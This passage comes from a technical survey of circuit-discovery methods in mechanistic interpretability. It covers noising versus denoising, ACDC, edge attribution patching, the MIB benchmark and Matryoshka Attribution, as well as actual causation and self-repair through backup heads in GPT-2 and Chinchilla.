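| IOI | Unrelated names replace all the names | 0.509 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Agreement was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL.

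Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that agreement depends on how similar the two prompts are. The IOI rows support this well, because they share a model and a task. But the greater-than prompts differ by only two digits, so similar wording doesn't reliably mean similar activations. A rank correlation also gives every head equal weight, including the many with almost no effect, whose order may be partly noise, so the low figures don't prove that the two methods disagree about the important heads.

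Researchers test circuit-finding methods on some networks that have almost no interaction. Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found an interaction below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so a component and its bypass rarely affect the same operation. A method can therefore do well on compiled programs without being tested on the interactions that make trained networks difficult.

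### The IOI heads measured both ways

In the IOI circuit, the disagreement extends to important heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects on 1,000 prompt pairs, using counterfactual prompts with three unrelated names. The table gives the average effects on the logit difference for eight heads, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets.

| Head | Group | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
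|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
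| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Head 9.9 resembles an input to an OR gate. If we insert its clean output into a run about three other people, the logit of "Mary" rises by 2.575 relative to that of "John". If we remove that output from the clean run (noising), the logit difference falls by only 0.294, because changes elsewhere in the model make up for most of the loss. Head 9.9 would rank twelfth by the noising effect alone, even though it is the strongest name mover in the circuit.

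Head 9.6 has the second-highest denoising effect, but replacing its output in the clean run improves the model's answer. Negative head 10.7 may partly explain this reversal. It normally lowers the logit difference by 1.249, but raises it by 0.27 once all three name movers are ablated. Removing one name mover could therefore also reduce how much 10.7 lowers the logit difference. Interactions can reverse the sign of an effect in epidemiology too. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a study of *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in which drinking alcohol made infection more likely in younger people and less likely in older ones.

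The four backup heads that behave like name movers also rank lower by noising (between 15 and 128) than by denoising (between 4 and 12). All nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads rank in the top 26 (the size of the circuit) by noising, but only head 5.5 does by denoising, at rank 19.

The counterfactual prompts help explain why denoising misses these heads. These prompts repeat no name, so heads that detect repetition find none. Restoring the output of one such head might still shift the model's attention from one name to another, but neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in the counterfactual prompt, so the shift can do little to favour "Mary" over "John". Restoring a name mover's clean output has an immediate effect because that output already carries "Mary". On these prompts, denoising mostly finds heads that carry the answer, and noising also finds heads that help the model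 select it.

We could nearly eliminate the disagreement by using counterfactual prompts that swap the two names, but this would hide part of the circuit. Because both prompts then repeat a name, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising, even though one of them, head 5.5, ranked second with unrelated names. A small interaction therefore doesn't show that we have found everything relevant. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring what each component tracks, and broad ones for confirming a whole circuit.

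The denoising effect also varies widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation across prompt pairs exceeds the size of its average. Head 10.0, for instance, has an average effect of 0.821 and a standard deviation of about 1.05. With 1,000 pairs, the average is precise, but it predicts the effect on any one prompt poorly.

### Patching several components together

Most studies score components one at a time and then use the scores to choose a set. The effect of noising the whole set can differ from the sum of the individual effects, because the components in it also interact with each other. Write *Y*∅ for the output of the clean run and *Y*_S for its output with every component in the set *S* noised. For two components *A* and *B*, the cross-interaction is

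$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = (Y_{B} - Y_{AB}) - (Y_{\varnothing} - Y_{A})$$

This is the noising effect of *A* once *B* is already noised, minus its ordinary noising effect. Exchanging *A* and *B* gives the same number. For a larger set, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

$$Y_{\varnothing} - Y_{S} = \sum_{M \in S} \text{noising}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T)$$

where the last sum covers every pair, every group of three, and so on. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such groups.

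The signs are the reverse of those for a single component's interaction. The cross-interaction is −1 in an AND gate, because removing one input makes the other useless, and +1 in an OR gate, because removing one input makes the other essential.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested two of the early MLPs that GPT-2 small uses for the greater-than task. Replacing an MLP's output with an average lowered the score by 0.374 for layer 1 and by 0.517 for layer 2. Replacing both outputs lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. The two MLPs are partly redundant, so testing them separately understates their joint importance.

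Noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but noising all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Noising all the heads also had the smaller effect in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Noising the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact. When the circuit was already noised, it raised the logit difference by 1.08, which means that those heads had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two sets of heads is the difference between these two effects, −2.52.

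This also complicates circuit faithfulness, which reflects the effect of the heads outside the circuit only while the circuit is working. The score also depends on the values that replace those heads' outputs. The change was 0.46 when Wang and colleagues used averages over many prompts, and 1.44 here, where the replacement values came from single prompts.

### What the sign of an interaction can't show

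Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that epidemiologists should treat this kind of interaction as useful information instead of a statistical nuisance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the same view of interactions in networks, noting that the name movers and most of the backup heads have negative interactions, while the heads that detect repetition and pass on its position have positive ones. Measuring the interaction also takes little extra compute, since a researcher who already noises a component needs only one more patched run to denoise it.

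But we can't tell a head's role from the sign. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions, although the former help the model and the latter harm it. Their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads differ. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with an induction, duplicate token or previous token head have negative cross-interactions, as we'd expect if the S-inhibition heads depend on information from those earlier heads. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions. For example, the noising effect of head 10.7 goes from −1.25 to −0.62 without S-inhibition head 8.6, and their cross-interaction is positive because the harm has halved.

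A negative interaction is just as ambiguous, because it does not reliably identify backup heads, which should matter more once the name movers are noised. For three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers, noising all the name movers changed their effects by at most 0.02. The clearest backup behaviour came from heads with interactions close to zero. The noising effect of head 10.2 (interaction −0.07) rose from 0.05 to 0.31. That of head 11.2 (interaction 0.002) went from −0.36 to 0.24, so the head changed from harming the task to helping it.

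A head's interaction compares only two states of the rest of the network, one for each prompt. Many relationships change at once between those states, and some of them may offset each other. To find out which other component a head depends on, we have to change that component separately. GPT-2 small has a manageable 10,296 pairs of heads, but testing pairs can also miss a backup that appears only when several heads are disabled together. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by disabling all three name movers at once, after working out what the name movers did.

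## How are graphs of many components found?

Patching shows that S-inhibition head 8.6 and name mover 9.9 both matter for IOI, but a graph also has to show which heads affect which. To find out whether 8.6 acts through 9.9, we have to intervene on the connection between them.

### Patching one connection

The residual stream makes this possible, because a component's input is the sum of the text's embedding and all earlier outputs. We can therefore change a single term in that sum. To patch the edge from a sender *w* to a receiver *v*, we replace the receiver's input with

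$$\text{in}_v - w(x) + w(x')$$

Only *v* gets the counterfactual signal, and every other component still gets *w*(*x*). If *v* is an attention head, the edge can end at its queries, keys or values.

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit using path patching, a version of this method. They would use the following steps to test whether head 8.6 affects the queries of head 9.9.

1. Run the model on the clean and counterfactual prompts and save every head's output.
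2. Run the clean prompt again with 8.6 at its counterfactual value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Record the queries that 9.9 would compute.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, inserting those queries into 9.9, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads is a form of pinning. It blocks any route from head 8.6 to head 9.9 through a third head, but not routes through the MLPs, because the MLPs recompute their outputs.

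Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of complete paths from input to output. They give each path its own copy of the prompt. A two-layer network that computes *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x* has four paths, so it becomes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Setting *x*₃ to the counterfactual prompt, and the other copies to the clean one, changes only what *f*₁ receives from *f*₀.

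The standard account of induction heads was tested in a small attention-only model. On the scale used, 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% reproduces the model's loss on every example. The standard account had looked right from attention patterns, but it scored 28.2%, so it left out most of the effect. Adding paths in which first-layer heads pass on information about the token at their own position raised the score to 48.6%.

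Searching through paths is much harder than testing a few of them. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or none, and through the MLP or around it. That makes (13 × 2)¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths at a single text position. Automated methods therefore search over edges.

### ACDC

The best-known early method is Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to automate what researchers had been doing by hand. ACDC works backwards from the output.

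1. Start with the whole wiring graph, a set of paired prompts and a threshold τ. Save every activation on the counterfactual prompts.
2. Take one of the edges into the output and replace its signal with the counterfactual value.
3. Compare the resulting predictions with the full model's, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the divergence rises by less than τ, delete the edge, which leaves its signal at the counterfactual value from then on. Otherwise, restore it.
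4. After testing all the edges into the output, do the same for the component before it, and so on back to the input.

If *G* is the full model and *H* the graph that remains so far, the rule is to delete an edge *e* when

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

### A graph of five edges

Suppose a feature *X* of the prompt is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Two components *A* and *B* use it to produce an output *Y*:

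$$A = X, \qquad B = 0.8X + 0.2A, \qquad Y = \min(4,\; 3A + 3B)$$

The wiring graph has five edges: *X* → *A*, *X* → *B*, *A* → *B*, *A* → *Y* and *B* → *Y*. The output is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. The components *A* and *B* are partly redundant because either can bring *Y* to 3 without the other. We can measure the error as the output's distance from 4 instead of the KL divergence, and set τ to 0.5.

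- *B* → *Y*: without this signal *Y* is 3, so the error rises by 1 and the edge stays.
- *A* → *Y*: the error again rises by 1 and the edge stays.
- *A* → *B*: *B* falls to 0.8, but 3 + 2.4 is still above 4, so nothing changes. ACDC deletes the edge.
- *X* → *B*: *B* falls to 0 and *Y* to 3, so the edge stays.
- *X* → *A*: *A* falls to 0 and *Y* to 2.4, so the edge stays.

The result is two parallel routes. Other settings give other graphs:

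| τ | Order of testing | Edges that remain | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | *A* → *B* before *X* → *B* | *X* → *A*, *A* → *Y*, *X* → *B*, *B* → *Y* | 4 |
| 0.5 | *X* → *B* before *A* → *B* | *X* → *A*, *A* → *Y*, *A* → *B*, *B* → *Y* | 3.6 |
| 2 | *B* → *Y* before *A* → *Y* | *X* → *A*, *A* → *Y* | 3 |
| 2 | *A* → *Y* before *B* → *Y* | *X* → *B*, *B* → *Y* | 2.4 |

*B* gets its information directly from the input in the first graph and entirely from *A* in the second. With the higher threshold, ACDC deletes whichever of the two output edges it tests first, and the other then becomes essential. A threshold of 0.1 would give the first graph in either order, so a lower threshold can remove this ambiguity, but in a real network it also keeps many more edges.

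The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total damage. Conmy and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges, so many deletions that each do little damage could together make the circuit's output very different from the model's.

### What ACDC recovered

Both problems appeared in the original experiments. On a two-layer model, Conmy and colleagues got better results by testing a layer's heads in increasing order of index, even though this numbering is arbitrary. They also built a small transformer containing an OR gate, and ACDC kept only one of the gate's two inputs.

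For IOI, ACDC with a threshold of 0.0575 found a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. It contained no negative name movers. Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 added them, but the circuit then had 443 edges and included heads that the manual analysis had not found, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, ACDC missed the negative name movers at every threshold, because removing them raises the logit difference.

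The threshold mattered even more in a task where a four-layer model predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. ACDC kept 258 of 1,377 edges at τ = 0.005 and 34 at τ = 0.095. The smaller graph closely matched a 37-edge circuit that other researchers had found by hand. But its mean logit difference was −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it gave the correct answer a lower logit than a wrong one. The manual circuit's mean was almost as low, at −1.6. Agreement with an earlier circuit is therefore weak evidence that a method works, and Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits probably contain surplus edges and lack important ones.

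### Deletion here and in causal discovery

ACDC's loop resembles the pruning step of the intervention-only algorithm, which holds a variable's other candidate causes fixed, changes one cause and checks whether the variable responds. ACDC instead measures the response at the final output. It also holds less fixed, since only the edges it has already deleted stay at their counterfactual values, while the rest of the graph keeps recomputing from the clean prompt.

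The two procedures give different answers for the five-edge graph. If we pin *X* at 1 and change *A* from 1 to 0, *B* falls by 0.2, so the intervention-only algorithm keeps *A* → *B* at any threshold below 0.2. ACDC deletes that edge because it isn't needed to compute *Y*.

The intervention-only algorithm has also been proven to recover the true graph under its assumptions, whatever order it tests the arrows in. ACDC guarantees only that each deletion raised the error by less than τ at the time. It tests each edge only once, even though later deletions can make a discarded edge important or a retained one useless.

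### Edge attribution patching

ACDC is also slow, since every edge needs its own forward pass. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For each edge, it multiplies the change in the sender's output by the sensitivity of the final output to the receiver's input:

$$\text{EAP}(w \to v) = \big(w(x) - w(x')\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial Y}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}\right|_{x}$$

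We get the sender's outputs from two forward passes and every gradient from one backward pass, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). We then rank the edges by score and keep as many as we want.

The formula is a linear approximation of the output around the clean prompt. The largest term it omits is usually −½δᵀ*H*δ, where δ is the change in the sender's output and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. The interaction from the previous section also depends on second derivatives, but it combines changes in two different places, whereas this error arises from a single edge.

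The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, reduces the error by averaging the gradient over *m* points between the two prompts:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(w \to v) = \big(w(x) - w(x')\big)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial Y}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}\right|_{x^{(i)}}, \qquad x^{(i)} = \tfrac{i}{m}\,x + \big(1 - \tfrac{i}{m}\big)\,x'$$

Here *x* and *x*′ are the prompts' embeddings, since we can't average two words. A second variant interpolates the activations layer by layer instead, which takes more computation.

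In the five-edge graph, the output is flat around the clean prompt because of the cap at 4, so every gradient there is zero:

| Edge | Exact noising effect | EAP | EAP-IG, *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* → *A* | 1.6 | 0 | 2.16 |
| *A* → *Y* | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| *B* → *Y* | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| *X* → *B* | 0.4 | 0 | 1.44 |
| *A* → *B* | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

EAP can't distinguish these edges. EAP-IG ranks them sensibly, but its scores don't converge on the noising effect. With more points, its score for *A* → *Y* approaches 2, midway between the edge's noising effect of 1 and denoising effect of 3. Adding points therefore changes what we measure as well as making the measurement more accurate.

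Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC, even though EAP relies on an approximation. The result surprised them, and they suggested running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

### Faithfulness and completeness

These comparisons need a way to score circuits without a manual answer. Let *m*(*C*) be the average logit difference when every edge outside circuit *C* carries its counterfactual value. If *N* is the full network and ∅ the empty circuit, the circuit faithfulness of *C* is

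$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The four graphs in the ACDC table have circuit faithfulness of 1, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6.

A circuit can score well while omitting a backup route. Completeness is a stricter criterion, under which the circuit and the network must also respond alike to further damage. For every subset *K* of the circuit, the following gap should be small:

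$$\big|\, m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K) \,\big|$$

If we remove *A* → *Y* from both the full network and the circuit that kept only *X* → *A* and *A* → *Y*, the circuit's output falls to 0, but the full network still outputs 3 through *B*. The two outputs differ by 3, even though the circuit's faithfulness was 75% before the removal.

For the 26 IOI heads, the noising results in the previous section give two of these gaps, 1.44 with nothing removed and 1.08 with the whole circuit removed. Checking every subset would take 2²⁶ comparisons, so in practice researchers can only check a sample.

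### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until 2025, researchers mostly compared methods on their own choice of tasks and metrics. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to standardise these choices. Its circuit track uses IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each used only on the tasks it can do. GPT-2 small, for example, is used only for IOI because it gets just 6% of the multiple-choice questions right.

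Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, which the benchmark summarises in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards finding components that help with the task, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, rewards matching the model, including its harmful components, so 0 is best. These are some of the original CMD results:

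| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | ARC Challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

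Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG on inputs performs best overall, but its advantage on CMD is slight. Its average CMD over the eleven task and model combinations they report is about 0.07, compared with 0.08 for plain EAP and 0.09 for EAP-IG on activations. Without the Qwen IOI result, plain EAP would have the best average.

Exact edge patching did poorly on Qwen, even though the gradient methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may partly explain the result. It also scores each edge separately, which ignores interactions between edges. Circuits built from whole nodes did badly because including a node means including all its outgoing edges, so they can't be as sparse as circuits built from individual edges.

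The benchmark also favours methods that use the same counterfactual prompts as its own evaluation. Replacing EAP's counterfactual values with averages raised its CMD on GPT-2 small from 0.03 to 0.29.

A public competition followed later that year. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions.

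### Matryoshka Attribution

A newer method leads the benchmark's public ranking. Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported in *Matryoshka attribution* (September 2026) that their edge circuits scored 5.6 on average, against 1.95 for the next entry. The improvement over the runner-up ranged from 46% to 343%, depending on the task and model.

Their method belongs to the mask-learning family, like UGS in the table. Such methods give every edge or node a weight between 0 and 1, mix its clean and counterfactual signals in that proportion, and adjust the weights by gradient descent. Usually the researcher has to balance performance against a penalty for size, and train again for each size of circuit. Matryoshka Attribution instead trains one ranking for all sizes:

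1. Give each component a score *s*, starting at 0.
2. Pick a random budget *k* and find the constant *c* for which the weights σ(*s* + *c*) add up to *k*, where σ is the logistic function.
3. Run the model with its components mixed according to these weights, and adjust the scores to improve the task metric.
4. Repeat with a new budget and a new pair of prompts.

If three components score 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives them weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives them weights of about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

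Arora and colleagues prove that a single step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. With further training, each score adapts to a network in which other components are already partly ablated, which addresses the weakness of testing edges one at a time.

The leading score of 5.6 does not show that the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. CPR is an area over an interval of length 1, so a circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits change the logit difference more than five times as much as the model does. Arora and colleagues trained their scores to maximise the logit difference, and leaving out components that oppose the right answer is one way to raise it. Conmy and colleagues saw the same effect in 2023, when circuits optimised for IOI reached logit differences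 above 15.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) evaluated the Matryoshka circuits that Arora and colleagues had released, in *Slaying the Hydra*, which proposes a rival method called JuntaLearner. They attribute most of the CPR lead to this overshoot. Over the benchmark's twelve combinations, the sum of 1 − CMD was 1.0 for the Matryoshka circuits and 9.1 for their own. That implies an average CMD of about 0.92 for Matryoshka, worse than the random edges in the table, although the comparison is loose because the released circuits consisted of whole nodes.

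Arora and colleagues recognise that CPR has no upper limit and gives little weight to small circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits containing at least half of the network, and a random ordering scores about 0.25 there. They therefore propose compactness, which measures how often the circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Matryoshka Attribution beats integrated gradients on this measure for some types of component and comes close behind for others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues likewise found that Matryoshka Attribution's faithfulness rises earlier than JuntaLearner's as circuits grow. The method therefore seems to find small sets of components that can perform a task, but a researcher who wants to know how the model performs it would have to train the scores to match the model's output instead of maximising it.

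## How are mediators found when other components can take over?

Noising head 9.9, the strongest name mover in the IOI circuit, barely lowers the logit difference, because other components compensate. Philosophers face a similar difficulty with the problem of actual causation, which asks which events caused an outcome on a particular occasion.

### Preemption and overdetermination

In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect before a backup can. If both rocks had hit at the same moment, and either alone would have shattered the bottle, it would be overdetermination.

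Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, write the preemption case as a structural causal model:

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \land \lnot SH, \qquad BS = SH \lor BH$$

*ST* and *BT* are 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, *SH* and *BH* are 1 if their rocks hit, and *BS* is 1 if the bottle shatters. In the story, every variable is 1 except *BH*.

The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have been different without the event. If we set *ST* to 0, *SH* becomes 0, *BH* becomes 1, and the bottle still shatters. If we set *BT* to 0, nothing else changes. The test therefore fails to identify Suzy's throw as a cause and can't distinguish it from Billy's, which never touched the bottle.

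### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition lets us hold some other facts fixed while we change the suspected cause. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause.

Formally, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of *Y* = *y* if it meets three conditions:

1. *X* = *x* and *Y* = *y* both actually happened.
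2. There is a set of variables *W* and an alternative value *x*′ such that, if we set *X* to *x*′ and hold everything in *W* at its actual value, *Y* no longer equals *y*.
3. No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions. (This matters when *X* is a set of variables.)

*W* is the witness set, and it may be empty.

| Change | Witness | *SH* | *BH* | *BS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ST* = 0 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
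| *ST* = 0 | *BH* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *BT* = 0 | any | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Holding a witness fixed means pinning it at the value it actually had. This restriction excludes Billy as a cause, because if we could pin *SH* at 0, whether the bottle shatters would depend on his throw. Halpern (2015) introduced the restriction in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* and proved that the new definition is stricter than the two earlier versions. He knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and thinks the best we can do is show that it is useful.

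Pinning resolves preemption, but to detect overdetermination we have to change several variables at once. Suppose two fires each suffice to burn down a building, so that *Y* = *X*₁ ∨ *X*₂, and both *X*₁ and *X*₂ are 1. Removing the first fire doesn't change the outcome, and no witness set helps, because holding the second fire at its actual value keeps it burning. Under the modified definition, the cause is the pair of fires, and each fire is only part of it.

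### The problem of switches

Lee and Bareinboim think the Halpern-Pearl definition accepts too much. Suppose a switch sends current through one of two circuits, and a light comes on if either circuit is live:

$$C_1 = S, \qquad C_2 = \lnot S, \qquad Y = C_1 \lor C_2$$

The light is on whichever way the switch is set. But if *S* is 1 and we hold *C*₂ at its actual value of 0, setting *S* to 0 turns the light off, so the switch's position counts as a cause under the definition. Lee and Bareinboim say that the switch only changes the route to an outcome that would have happened anyway.

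Lee and Bareinboim's rival definition allows as witnesses only variables that the intervention leaves unchanged, though it may hold them at any value. It also requires every intermediate step between cause and outcome to be a cause, and the alternative value must not qualify as a cause in the same way. The switch does not qualify as a cause under this definition, because changing it changes both circuits and leaves no witness. Suzy's throw qualifies with Billy's throw held at 0, and each fire qualifies with the other held at 0. Lee and Bareinboim believe this is the first definition in this framework to get all three cases right, though it so far covers only single-variable causes.

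The change would matter in a network, because the rival definition wouldn't allow a backup head as a witness if the head changes when we ablate a name mover. In one version of the story, Billy holds back because he sees Suzy throw, and Lee and Bareinboim classify this version as a switch. A name mover that suppresses its backup resembles Suzy here, so under their definition it might not be a cause of the answer. The circuit-finding work below follows Halpern and Pearl.

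### Missed causes in networks

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers rely on the simple counterfactual test and so miss some causes. Backup heads are a case of preemption. Overdetermination could arise if two neurons each drive a third close to its maximum. Removing either one would then make little difference, so a search that ablates neurons one at a time would discard both.

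Even if a fast search misses only a few components, Mueller argues that the omissions could be systematic, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Researchers also usually apply a threshold to decide what belongs in a circuit, so a partial cause can be excluded even when the search detects its small effect.

Mueller expects preemption to be easier to handle than overdetermination, because we can ablate the components we already know and see which others begin to matter. He also says that ordinary ablation finds the primary component and misses only the backup. This is true when the backup compensates partially, but if it compensates fully, we would miss both, as with the two rocks. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of several causes often add up.

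Counterfactual dependence also isn't always transitive. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output can therefore leave out the steps that build an important intermediate variable. Mueller found an example of this in Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. A previous circuit contained a feature for "the next number" with nothing feeding into it. When he repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target, he found earlier features that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

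### Self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues measured how much a larger model compensates for damage. They ran a 32-layer model from the Chinchilla family, with 7 billion parameters, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last text token, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on another prompt, and averaged the results over 15 such replacements.

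One study compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of ablating that layer. The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation should also disrupt the later layers that use the missing output, but in most layers the total effect was smaller.

To find out why, they recorded every later layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted that answer was ablated.

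The compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, a linear relationship between direct effect and compensation explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response to ablating that layer came from the MLPs lowering the logit less, so self-repair doesn't always require another attention layer to take over.

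Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that even without dropout, training may sometimes break components, which would reward robustness. Their evidence covers one model and one kind of task, and concerns whole layers, so it doesn't show which heads compensate.

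### Self-repair as cancellation

McGrath and colleagues describe self-repair with a small model. A component *x* normally equals the input *u*, and a later component *f* responds to it:

$$y = x + f(x,u), \qquad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If we set *x* to 0, the output loses *u* along the direct path and gains *u* through *f*, so the total effect is zero. The same kind of cancellation made causal faithfulness fail in the three-variable model. If we hold *f* at its normal value of 0 and then set *x* to 0, the output falls from *u* to 0, and this drop is the direct effect.

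Pinning can also make a component look more important than it is. Suppose instead that *f* = −*x*, so the later component cancels whatever *x* writes and the output is always 0. Ablating *x* again has no total effect, and pinning *f* again reveals a direct effect of size *u*, even though *x* never influences the final answer here. To tell the two cases apart, we have to look at what *f* does in the intact run.

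*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to the IOI circuit. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. The logit difference fell sharply when the heads that the paper's method had identified as backups were also frozen at their outputs from the intact model.

### Finding a dormant backup

Pinning a backup requires knowing where it is. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each head twice. If *S* is a set of primary components, the score of head *u* is

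$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

where *ℰ* is the size of the change in the whole output distribution when we ablate *u*. An important head whose role stays the same scores zero, and so does an irrelevant one. Scoring every head takes only about two ablated runs per head, and the difference captures interactions of every order between *u* and *S*.

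With the three name movers as *S*, the method ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. To test whether any comparable damage would expose the same heads, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the name movers in depth and in effect on the output. Removing these sets instead gave about 40%, below chance.

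The score of 94.1% overstates how well the ranking separates backups from other heads, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups and the top of the ranking still mixes the two. The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues found the backups in a similar way. A simple measure of how each head's direct effect on the two names changed scored higher, at 97.1%.

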